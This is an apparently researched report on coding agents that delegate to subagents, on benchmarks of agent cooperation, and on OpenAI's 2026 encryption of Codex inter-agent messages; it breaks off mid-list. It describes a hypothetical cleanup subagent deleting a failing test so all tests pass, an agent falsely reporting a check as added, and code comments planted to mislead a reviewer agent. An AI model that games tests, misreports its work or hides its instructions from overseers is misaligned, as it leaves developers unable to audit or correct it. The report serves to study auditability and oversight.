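# Encrypted messages between AI coding agents: how the agents divide work, and who can check what they told each other

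## What it means for coding agents to delegate, encrypt and keep records

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read a software project's files, run commands and act on the results. Some coding tools now let one agent create others, assign each part of a job in a written message, and combine what they return, which engineers call orchestration. The root agent receives the user's request and gives the final answer. A subagent is an agent that another agent creates to do part of the work. A delegation message is the text in which one agent tells another what to do. The principal is the person or organisation they all act for.

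Delegation messages turn a person's request into instructions for coding agents, so anyone who later wants to know why a group of agents did something will look there first. Access to these messages became a pressing issue in June 2026, when OpenAI began encrypting them in its coding tool Codex so that the people who run the agents cannot read them.

### The agent loop and the context window

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI built the loop. A program on the developer's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. The program sends this prompt to the model on OpenAI's servers. The model processes the prompt as tokens (numbered fragments of text) and produces new tokens, which form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call,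 such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead. Bolin calls the whole process from request to answer a turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the entire conversation with every query, and the model works only from that text and its training. An agent's instructions and observations therefore form a finite text that somebody could in principle store and read to reconstruct events. But every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query, including output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter list of items. One item is an encrypted block, which the developer's machine stores but cannot decrypt, that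 carries over what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation.

The context window is also a major reason to split a job. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a concept guide for Codex users, describes two problems that begin well before the window is full. Test logs and command output bury useful information, which OpenAI calls context pollution, and the model's performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates, which it calls context rot. A subagent has its own context, so it can work through ten thousand lines of logs and add only a paragraph to the root agent's context. Several subagents can also work at the same time.

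Splitting a job among subagents uses more tokens, since each subagent runs the model separately. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Those figures come from research tasks with mid-2025 models, and the ratio for a coding job today may be quite different. OpenAI advises more caution when several agents write code at once than when they only read it, because their edits can conflict.

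Another drawback of delegation, mentioned less often, is that the summaries that keep the root agent's context clean also leave out details, and the user is one step further removed from those details. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to the same kind of delegation for people who build their own applications, includes a sample program in which three subagents review a proposed code change. The program discards all text except the final answer of the agent named `/root`, so a developer who runs it sees only that agent's summary of the subagents' summaries.

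### A missing test file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a web shop's login module to a new identity service and to "remove what we no longer need". The root agent creates three subagents. `/root/login` rewrites the module, `/root/tests` writes tests for the new version, and `/root/cleanup` removes the files that only the old module used. The root agent then reports that the new login works and that all tests pass. The following week, the developer notices that a test file is missing. It checked that an account locks after five wrong passwords, a rule the shop still wants but the new login does not enforce. The report was accurate, but all the tests passed only because the test that would have failed had been deleted.

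The cleanup subagent may have deleted the file because the developer's own wording covered it. The root agent may also have written a delegation message that didn't mention tests. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task, and that subagents misread short instructions or repeated one another's searches. Alternatively, the root agent may have written "keep every test" and the cleanup subagent deleted the file anyway, or `/root/tests` may have sent `/root/cleanup` a note that the old tests were obsolete. Each explanation puts the fault in a different place and calls for a different fix, and telling them apart depends mostly on the text of the messages.

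According to OpenAI's guide to delegation for its agent-sessions service, the root agent and its subagents share one filesystem, so a missing file looks the same whichever agent deleted it. A developer can instead use the session's records to find the turn in which the deletion command ran and check its subagent identifier, which is empty if the root agent ran the command. The developer can also inspect each subagent's saved history. But the entries for coordination between agents can omit the content of messages, and OpenAI warns that the stream of events is not a full transcript. The developer may therefore be able to establish which agent deleted the file but not see the instruction that led to the deletion.

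The subagent may have received more than the delegation message. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a blog post on the tool's source code, describes a setting that gives a new subagent none of its parent's conversation, the last few turns, or all of it. If `/root/cleanup` inherited the whole conversation, its prompt also included the developer's original wording.

Permissions are also part of the evidence. According to OpenAI's setup guide for Codex, also titled *Subagents*, a subagent inherits the user's sandbox (the limits on what it may touch) and the user's choices about which actions need approval. A developer who allows the root agent to delete files without asking therefore also allows the cleanup subagent to do so, knowingly or not.

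### Keys, ciphertext and signatures

Encryption uses a key, a secret string of bits, to turn a readable text (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). Someone with the right key can reverse the step. Hiding a text does not protect it from alteration. *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a random key sent in encrypted form over a public network. If someone changes the ciphertext on the way, the recipient decrypts it to a different random string and has no sure way to notice.

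Authenticated encryption closes this gap. Bozhko, in *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms*, defines it by two operations:

- Encrypt(K, N, A, P) = C
- Decrypt(K, N, A, C) = P, or FAIL

K is the secret key, P is the plaintext, and C is the ciphertext. N is a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. A is associated data, which stays readable but is also protected against tampering. In the login case, P might be the order to the cleanup subagent and A a line such as "from `/root` to `/root/cleanup`". Anyone who carries the message can read that line, but if they change it or a single bit of the ciphertext, decryption returns FAIL instead of the plaintext.

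The check proves that someone with the key produced the message. The same key, K, encrypts and decrypts, so if all four agents hold it, any of them could have written an order that passes the check, including one in `/root`'s name.

A digital signature can tell them apart. It uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer usually first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The signer then computes the signature from that string and the private key. A verifier hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the result against the signature. Because only the holder of the private key could have made the signature, the recipient can show it to a third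 party as proof of authorship. NIST calls this non-repudiation, since the signer cannot easily deny the message later. A signature does not hide the message, so a system that also needs secrecy must encrypt it.

A valid signature identifies the key that signed a message, but someone still has to connect that key to an identity. NIST points out that anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular owner. NIST adds that if a trusted party generates the key pair for someone else, the owner has to rely on that party not to pose as the owner. Coding agents do not come with their own keys, and if the company behind the tool generates the key for `/root/cleanup`, a valid signature shows that either the subagent's process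 or the company signed the message.

### Who can read the message at each point

"Encrypted" can describe three different arrangements, which differ in who can read a delegation message at each point on its route. In a tool that runs on the developer's machine and calls a model hosted elsewhere, the root agent's model generates the message on the provider's servers. The provider sends the message over the network to the developer's machine, where the tool creates the subagent and sends the message over the network again as part of the subagent's prompt.

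Encryption in transit separately protects each trip a message makes across the network. It usually relies on TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web pages. Bozhko notes that TLS 1.3 requires authenticated encryption. Eavesdroppers on the network see ciphertext, but the developer's machine and the provider's servers both have the plaintext, and the developer's machine can log it.

With provider-held encryption, the company that runs the model keeps the key. Codex encrypts the model's reasoning between steps this way. According to Bolin, the developer's machine receives the reasoning as ciphertext, stores it and sends it back with the next query, and OpenAI's server then decrypts it. The developer cannot read the reasoning stored on their machine, even though the agents act on their behalf.

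In end-to-end encryption, only the communicating parties hold the keys. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, states that confidentiality fails if anyone can decrypt the content at any intermediate point. The draft acknowledges that an "end" is hard to define, since it may be a user, a device or a set of devices. Agents make it harder to define because a model ordinarily needs the plaintext to act on a message. If a company hosts the model, that company's servers are therefore at one of the ends, however well the message was encrypted in transit.

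| Who can read the message? | Network | Relay service between two owners' agents | Machine of the person running the agents | Company running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Provider-held | no | no | no | yes |
| End-to-end | no | no | yes | yes, if it hosts the model at one end |

All three usually leave metadata visible, which shows who wrote to whom, when, and at what length. Forward secrecy, which Knodel counts among the necessary features of end-to-end systems, makes record-keeping harder. Systems usually achieve it by destroying old keys so that a thief who breaks in later cannot decrypt earlier messages. An investigator who has only the old ciphertext cannot decrypt them either. Unless one of the ends has kept the plaintext, the audit trail (the stored record from which someone can reconstruct what happened) will lack the text of the order.

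### Confidentiality, integrity, attribution and accountability

Confidentiality concerns who can read a message, and integrity concerns whether anyone altered it. Attribution establishes which agent sent a message or took an action, and which principal it was acting for. Accountability, unlike these technical properties, requires that an identifiable person or organisation answer for what happened, and that those entitled to an answer have evidence to judge that answer. The technical properties can supply some of this evidence, but a system can have any of them without accountability.

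Suppose the order to `/root/cleanup` was encrypted with a key held by the provider. Bolin reports that OpenAI keeps the decryption keys of customers who choose zero data retention, but not their data. If a tool handled delegation messages the same way, only the developer of the web shop would have the encrypted order, and only the provider would have the key. This is a sensible way to protect privacy but a poor basis for an inquiry, because neither could read the order without the other's cooperation.

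Suppose the company does cooperate, and the decrypted order reads "remove all files that only the old login uses". Its integrity is intact, because the text is exactly what the sender encrypted. But an integrity check does not show whether the order covered a test of account locking, or whether the root agent had good reason to interpret the developer's request so broadly. The check would pass whether the root agent wrote a careless order or the subagent disregarded a careful one.

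Attribution comes closer to establishing who is responsible. The session's records identify the cleanup subagent as the agent that ran the deletion, and a signature could tie the order to the root agent. NIST defines an "entity" broadly enough to include a device or a process, so nothing in the standard prevents a subagent from being a signer. But a process cannot compensate the shop or change how it will work next month. Responsibility for that could fall on the developer who let the agents delete files without asking, the colleague who approved the finished change, their employer, or the company that supplied the tool, and the subagent's signature does not establish which.

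Not every inquiry needs the text of every message. Anthropic reports that it diagnosed many failures of its research agents by monitoring patterns in their decisions and interactions, without monitoring the contents of individual conversations. That may well be enough for a subagent that searches endlessly or calls the wrong tool. In the login case, however, the pattern would be one message from `/root` to `/root/cleanup` followed by one deletion, whether `/root` gave a bad order or `/root/cleanup` disobeyed its order.

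Someone can also be held accountable when there is little technical evidence. The web shop might rule that whoever approves a change answers for it, whatever the agents did. No one would then have to decrypt anything to know whom to ask about the missing test. But that person might be answering for an order they could never read, and the shop would still not know whether to correct the developer's request, the root agent's instructions or the subagent's permissions.

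## How a root agent divides programming work, and how well coding agents cooperate

OpenAI offers delegation between agents in its coding tool, Codex, and in a separate hosted service for people who build their own applications. Codex coordinates the agents from a program on the developer's machine. The hosted service coordinates them on OpenAI's servers, and developers turn it on with one setting in a request. The hosted service is the better worked example because OpenAI documents every action an agent can take to coordinate with others and publishes the instructions it adds to each agent's prompt. In November 2026, the service was still in beta and ran on the GPT-5.6 models and several newer ones.

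### The agent tree and its six actions

The first agent is always `/root`. Every other agent's path begins with the path of the agent that created it, so anyone who reads the records later can see who created whom. In OpenAI's example, `/root` has created `/root/researcher` and `/root/reviewer`, and the reviewer has created `/root/reviewer/tester`. The last part of the path is only a label that the creating agent picked, so an agent labeled `tester` can also edit code if it has the tools.

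The agents coordinate through six actions. A model requests an action, OpenAI's servers carry it out, and the developer's program only receives a record of it.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it its first task |
| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn |
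| `wait_agent` | Makes the calling agent wait for an update in its mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Returns the tree, each agent's status and its last task message |

Codex has the same two ways of writing to an existing agent, and *Codex Source Dive (III)* explains why it needs both. A message waits in the mailbox and need not wake an idle agent, while a follow-up task can wake one. This separation keeps a passing remark from starting new work by accident. In the hosted service, no agent can give `/root` a follow-up task, but a subagent can still send it a message. A subagent's final answer goes straight to the agent that created it.

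A subagent can also take on a second task with its earlier conversation intact, so the instruction behind a particular action may be several messages old. Codex stores the link between each parent and child so that it can rebuild the tree after a restart.

### One pull request, three reviewers

The sample review program in OpenAI's guide requests three agents from the hosted service to review a pull request, which is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging them into the project. One agent checks correctness, one checks security and one looks for missing tests. The root agent should then reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a prioritised review with file and line references.

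Suppose the web shop from the earlier example had put its login change through this review before merging it. `/root` receives the request with the full list of changes, including the deletion of the account-locking test. It calls `spawn_agent` three times to create, say, `/root/correctness`, `/root/security` and `/root/missing_tests`. Each call contains a task name, a delegation message and a setting for how much of the conversation the new agent inherits. If a reviewer inherits none of it, `/root` has to copy the changes into the delegation message, and the reviewer sees only what `/root` copied.

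The three reviewers work at the same time, each in its own context. The sample request defines no tools, so they can only read the changes and reason about them. A developer could add a tool that runs the test suite, which any of the four agents could then request. The developer's program would run the tests and send back the output. The program can do this over an ordinary web connection only once every active agent has finished or is waiting for a tool. It can return each result as soon as it is ready if it uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions.

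Meanwhile `/root` calls `wait_agent`. The findings arrive as messages, each with a type, a recipient, a sender and text. `/root/missing_tests` might report the deleted test, and `/root/security` might report that the new login never locks an account. `/root` could recognise these as one problem and put it at the top of the review. It could also send `/root/correctness` a follow-up task to find out whether the new identity service locks accounts by itself. Or it could treat the deleted test as routine tidying and leave it out.

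The developer would have trouble noticing that omission. The service returns a record of every action and shows who sent and received each message, but OpenAI encrypts what one agent tells another. Another of OpenAI's sample programs writes any visible text from subagents to a separate log. A developer who wants to compare the root agent's review with what its reviewers wrote could start with that log.

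### The same tools for every agent

By default, three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree, not counting `/root`. Developers can raise this limit as high as they like. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how deep the tree grows or how many subagents a run creates in total, so even with the default setting, a run could use dozens of them, three at a time. The service does not support `max_tool_calls`, which caps the number of tool calls, or summaries of the model's reasoning, both of which would help a developer monitor a run.

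OpenAI adds its own instructions to each agent's prompt. Developers cannot edit or remove these instructions, but they can add to them, for instance to forbid subagents unless the user asks for them. OpenAI's text mostly explains the actions and the message format, and describes all the agents as "equally intelligent and capable" with the same tools. It includes no rule for a message that contradicts the user's request and no requirement that agents check each other's reports.

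The statement about tools is literally true, since every agent in the tree can use all the tools in the developer's request. Security engineers usually try to give each part of a system only the access it needs, but here the developer cannot do that by giving each agent its own list of tools. If the web shop adds a tool that merges pull requests so that `/root` can use it after a clean review, `/root/security` can use it too. That agent reviews code that a stranger may have written, possibly with comments meant to mislead a model.

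A developer can regain some control by checking which agent requests a tool. The developer's own program has to run any tool the developer defined, and each request includes the agent's name, so the program could refuse to merge anything unless the request comes from `/root`. OpenAI's samples run every call without checking which agent made it. The check works well for `/root`, whose name never changes, but less well for subagents, whose names a model makes up during the run. It does not stop a misled reviewer from sending `/root` a message that recommends the merge, and it does not cover tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, such as web search.

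Codex gives its users more control over subagents. According to OpenAI, as of June 2026 a developer could define custom agents in files, each with its own instructions, model and sandbox. OpenAI's example of a code reviewer can only read. Codex allowed six open agent threads by default and only one level of subagents, because deeper delegation can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents. A read-only sandbox restricts what a subagent can do, regardless of the messages it receives. But if the user loosens permissions during a session, Codex applies the looser setting to new subagents, even when an agent's file specifies a stricter one.

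### Claude Code teams and the C compiler

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has subagents and a looser arrangement called agent teams. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams as experimental, and they are off until the user enables them. One session acts as the lead. According to Anthropic, it fills a shared task list, creates teammates and combines their findings at the end. Sometimes it creates ordinary subagents instead, and because both appear in the same panel, the user cannot tell from the panel alone whether a team has formed.

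In OpenAI's service, one agent sends another its work in a message, whereas teammates in a Claude Code team can claim the next task themselves from the shared list. *Claude Code Swarms*, a blog post on the feature, says each teammate is a complete Claude Code session with its own context, a task can wait for other tasks to finish, and teammates can write to one another directly. Claude Code stores these messages in mailbox files on the user's machine, with the sender's name, the text and the time.

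A lock keeps two teammates from claiming the same task, but two different tasks can still require changes to the same file. Usage notes on SkillsMP, a site where people share instructions for coding agents, advise against using teams for such work because teammates overwrite each other's edits.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 account of a much larger project, in which 16 Claude agents worked in parallel on a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler could build a working Linux kernel. They had GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference, an advantage that most coding jobs lack. With such a reference, an agent can test its own part against a correct answer and does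 not have to rely on what other agents tell it.

In some of their experiments, Lyu and colleagues told the main agent to list the files each subagent owned and to "never let two subagents write the same file". This sensible rule may not prevent every conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers 715 pairs of pull requests that coding agents had in progress at the same time. In 47.3% of the textual conflicts, the two agents had edited entirely different files. Git, the usual tool for combining code changes, compares two whole branches with their common starting point, so older changes on a branch can conflict as well as the agent's own.

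### Two agents against one

The best-known test of cooperation is *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same version of the code. The features are compatible but affect overlapping code. In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the project. The two agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt. Afterwards the researchers merge both sets of changes, use a small model to settle trivial formatting conflicts, and run hidden tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

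Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent did. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, which must have been easier, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The comparison puts the pairs at a disadvantage because, unlike the solo agent, neither member of a pair has read both feature descriptions. A root agent that splits up a job has read the whole request, so these figures apply better to colleagues with separate assignments than to a root agent and its subagents. The models are also more than a year old.

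CooperBench (2026) reports different results from a May 2026 rerun with GPT-5.5. Pairs with a shared Git repository passed 51% of tasks and a single agent passed 56%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance with about 650 tasks in each condition. Pairs passed 61% in a third arrangement, where one agent was the lead and both had a shared task list and a scratchpad for notes. The lead built its own feature, then merged in its partner's work and reran the tests, which added a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the partner had finished.

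CooperBench removed parts of this arrangement one at a time on about 50 tasks. The team passed 31 of 50 with the complete version, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. It passed 35 of 50 without the formal protocol, under which the lead spent turns reminding its partner to mark tasks as done. The samples are small, but shared notes seem to have helped much more than extra messages about progress.

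Most of the remaining problems came from combining the agents' work. Without a lead, 32% of all pairs submitted identical changes, because each agent had pulled in the other's work and both ended up with the same single feature. With a lead, 87% of the failures occurred because the merged program was too broken for any test to run. CooperBench did not record token use, so it is unknown how many tokens the lead's five-point advantage over a single agent required.

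By June 2026, two models working together did worse than one alone only when the pair had no lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) still reported to general readers that month that pairs do worse, without limiting the claim to pairs that lack a lead.

### Errors that come from communication

In the original CooperBench experiment, agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to how many tasks a pair passed. Khatua and colleagues explain that messages helped agents agree on where to edit, but not on what to build. Pairs that exchanged a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not, and successful pairs named more files and line numbers. But one pair agreed fully on who would edit which lines and still failed because they never discussed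 which values their code should use.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% failed because an agent broke a commitment, and the rest because communication broke down, such as when a question went unanswered. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and could not have tested it, because the two worked on separate copies and the message was the only evidence.

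In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues studied two agents that work for different developers on the same project. They built 155 tasks of two requests each. In contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that a simple merge can't combine, although a joint solution exists. In complementary tasks, the two pieces have to fit together, for example by agreeing on whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks and counted a success only when the final code satisfied both requests.

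| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved | Token cost on contradictory tasks (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Root agent with both requests, one subagent for each | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
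| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's exact request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

The root agent in the second row could not write code but still did almost as well as one agent working alone. It had read both requests and could take each into account when it wrote the delegation messages. The last row also suggests that seeing both requests helps. Agents that could only ask each other questions solved 20% of the contradictory tasks, while agents that also had the exact wording of their partner's request solved 56%. The researchers also told the second group to solve both problems together, which may explain part of the gain.

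Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools had the same difficulty. Their average score on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents. Their root agents scored 46%, lower than Opus 4.8's.

Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents usually wrote to each other about the right things, but then read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a sound design and each left the merging to the other. More information did not always help. When one agent took over from another, it overwrote its predecessor's work in 15% of handovers if it saw only the current code, and in 30% if it also saw the history of edits. Agents that saw the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request, judged them to be failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as existing code and built on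 them.

Some incompatible changes merge without a conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop's price list. One agent adds a cache, a stored copy of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent adds a bulk update function that writes straight to the database without clearing the cache. Both changes pass their tests and Git merges them, but after a bulk update the shop still shows the old price.

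The researchers built tasks of this kind from 12 real helper functions in Django, a framework for websites. When GPT-5.5 worked on them without seeing the other change, the combined code worked in 3 of 108 runs. When it received a short, accurate message describing the other change, the combined code worked in 89 of 108. The researchers generated that message from a finished change, whereas agents working in parallel would have to describe code they have not finished writing, which is harder.

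Xia and colleagues also tried 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django's history. Combining the changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. Human reviewers had probably already made those changes compatible, so the result does not show that such failures are rare while work is still in progress. But it suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. All three teams of researchers built tasks in which the agents' work overlaps or depends on a shared interface, so a developer cannot use their failure rates to estimate how often an ordinary job would go wrong.

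### When the extra agents are worth their cost

Lyu and colleagues came closest to ordinary use of coding agents. They gave Codex whole programs to build and compared one agent working alone with a main agent allowed to delegate. The agents had only a written specification for 30 of the tasks, and for another 30 they also had a working copy of the original program, which they could run but not read. Hidden tests determined the score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent delegated in every run and typically started between seven and ten subagents.

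On the specification tasks, delegation raised the average share of tests passed from 67.7% to 70.6% and the cost per run from $3.02 to $11.56. With a working copy to compare against, the score rose from 76.2% to 77.4% and the cost from $5.69 to $18.32. Both gains are smaller than the average difference between two runs of the same arrangement on one task, which was about seven points. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. A main agent with subagents on a smaller model also cost more than a single agent, and it scored lower.

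OpenAI's own figures on another benchmark suggest a gain of similar size. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and at 91.9 in a mode that uses subagents.

Delegation can save time when the pieces are separate. On the specification tasks, where each module is tested separately, groups of agents had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, while single agents had passed 16.9%. Groups had no early lead on the other tests, which run the complete program and so can't pass until the modules are joined.

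The groups gained more on hard tasks. On 16 difficult programs, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Lyu and colleagues then gave a single agent a short extra instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing anything and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. That instruction alone raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. Single agents had been stopping too early, as soon as their own narrow checks passed. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer without being told to, and subagents added only 2.8 points to its score on the same tasks.

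Some advantages remained in very long runs. On one of three tasks that ran for many hours, a program that displays the differences between files, the group clearly beat the single agent even at equal cost. The single agent had written 7,728 lines in one file, whereas the group had spread its code over 22. Fresh contexts also helped. A single agent made faster early progress when the researchers cleared its conversation every three hours than when it carried on in the same session. But each arrangement ran only once on the task that the group won.

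Delegation had mixed results in a smaller test of Claude Code with Opus 5.5. It raised the score from 90.7% to 95.5% on ten tasks with a working copy, at about three times the cost. On ten tasks with only a specification, it lowered the score from 94.4% to 90.5%, mostly because of a single task.

These results fit OpenAI's advice to delegate independent, clearly bounded work and to prefer one agent when each step depends on the last or when several agents would change the same thing. But a root agent has to judge this before the work begins. Lyu and colleagues also had Codex build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent kept the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's list of currently running functions. No agent had the job of providing that access, and its absence accounted for 69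 of the 76 tests that the group failed and the single agent passed. The program could have failed in this way even if every subagent had followed its delegation message exactly.

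## Codex encrypts what one agent tells another

To find out why the Lua interpreter failed, a developer would probably start with the main agent's delegation messages, which would show the gap between the subagents' tasks. Until June 2026, Codex users could read such messages in their local session logs. For some models, Codex now stores them as ciphertext that only OpenAI can decrypt.

### The change and the complaint

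On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged pull request #26210, "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", into the public source code of Codex. MultiAgentV2 is the newer of two protocols that Codex uses to create subagents and pass messages between them. The change encrypts the text that an agent writes when it calls `spawn_agent`, `send_message` or `followup_task`. OpenAI did not change the older protocol, MultiAgentV1. The first release with encrypted messages, version 0.138.0, came out on 8 June, according to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026).

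On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed issue #28058 in Codex's public bug tracker. In *Regression*, Remizov (2026) objected that the update had removed the readable audit trail of tasks and asked OpenAI to store a readable copy beside the encrypted one. According to *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a French news report, he added that nobody wants to build Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, and then be unable to audit it. Some developers stopped using subagents.

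At first, developers could avoid the encryption by leaving MultiAgentV2 off. But issue #31097, dated 4 July, reported that GPT-5.5 used MultiAgentV2 even when the user had disabled it. Ten days later, OpenAI released Codex 0.144.4, whose model list made MultiAgentV2 compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, explains that the requirement for Sol is in the model's metadata and overrides the user's setting. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three, stayed on the older protocol, so its messages remained readable.

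Sources disagree on whether Codex still encrypts messages between agents for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, published on 15 July, reported that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to readable messages. Two days later, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed it as encrypted. Vaughan's entry is based on the bug report of 4 July, so The Decoder's account is probably more current.

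| Tool and date | Model | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | Encrypted, whatever the user's setting |
| Codex, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Readable |
| Codex, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Encrypted early in the month, apparently readable again by the middle |
| Hosted service, November 2026 | All GPT-5.6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Encrypted |

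Vaughan reported on 25 July that an OpenAI contributor had declined the changes requested in the complaint because the protocol was still under development. Two days later, Vaughan (2026) described the issue as still open, with 27 interactions and no official answer. By the end of July, OpenAI had also not explained why it made the change.

In its more recent guide to its hosted service, from November 2026, OpenAI still defined a message between agents as an encrypted item and made no exception for any of the GPT-6 models listed. The guide does not cover Codex, so it does not show whether a Codex user with a GPT-6 model can read the messages. The two tools can differ even for the same model, as Luna's messages were readable in Codex but encrypted in the hosted service.

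### The route of one message

Suppose the developer of the web shop runs the login job in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the root agent decides to create the cleanup subagent. *Codex Is Still Open Source*, a blog post on the change, traces the path such an order takes:

1. On OpenAI's servers, the root agent's model generates a call to `spawn_agent` that contains the message "Remove all files that only the old login uses."
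2. The Responses API, the interface through which Codex queries OpenAI's models, encrypts the message before it sends the call to the developer's machine.
3. Codex stores the ciphertext on that machine and starts the subagent. It has no key, so it cannot read the order.
4. Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the Responses API in the subagent's first query.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts it, and the subagent's model receives the order as ordinary text.

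The subagent then requests commands, and Codex runs them on the developer's machine. That machine deletes the files without ever having held a readable version of the order to delete them, although it received the order from OpenAI's servers and sent it back.

Codex writes the message in two places, and the update changed both. One is the logged call to `spawn_agent`. The other is a record named `InterAgentCommunication`, which has separate fields for readable and encrypted text. For the cleanup order, they would look roughly like this:

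| Stored item | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `message` in the logged call | "Remove all files that only the old login uses." | ciphertext |
| `content` in the record | "Remove all files that only the old login uses." | empty |
| `encrypted_content` in the record | not used | ciphertext |

The readable text no longer appears in the session history, the files from which Codex can restore a session, or the traces it can export to monitoring tools. *Codex Is Still Open Source* found no code in the public program that could recover the readable text. The developers also removed the preview of encrypted tasks from the program's display. On 14 July, OpenAI merged a further pull request, #33030, which removed the task text from what `list_agents` returns.

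The encryption is provider-held rather than end-to-end, so it hides nothing from OpenAI. The developer's machine passes on text it cannot read, as a relay does in an end-to-end messaging service, but here the relay belongs to the party the agents work for. A thief who copied the log could not read the instructions between agents, but would still get the user's request, the commands and much of the code. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its compliance service for large customers keeps a readable copy.

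Vaughan advises developers to make Codex ask for approval before it creates a subagent, because he says the approval prompt would show the order before encryption. That is hard to reconcile with the route above, in which OpenAI's server encrypts the order before it reaches the machine that displays the prompt. Vaughan's diagram in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* also puts the encryption on OpenAI's side. Unless Codex receives the unencrypted text by some other route, a developer who approves the cleanup subagent does so without having read its order.

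The Decoder reports that, according to several developers, some handoffs to subagents failed because the server could not decrypt the message. This sometimes happened even when the root agent and the subagent used the same model, so a mismatch between models cannot be the whole explanation. The Decoder does not say how often handoffs failed or why the server could not decrypt the messages. On 21 July, OpenAI released version 0.145.0, which included work to stabilise MultiAgentV2 and may have reduced the failures.

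A failed handoff is harder to repair when the message is encrypted, because the developer cannot copy readable instructions from the log into a new session. If the server rejects the ciphertext, the root agent has to write the instructions again, and the developer cannot check whether the new version matches the old one.

### What the developer can still read

The encryption covers less than some of the complaints suggest. After the update, a Codex user can still read:

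- the request they gave the root agent
- when Codex created each subagent
- the tools each subagent used and the commands it ran
- the output of those commands
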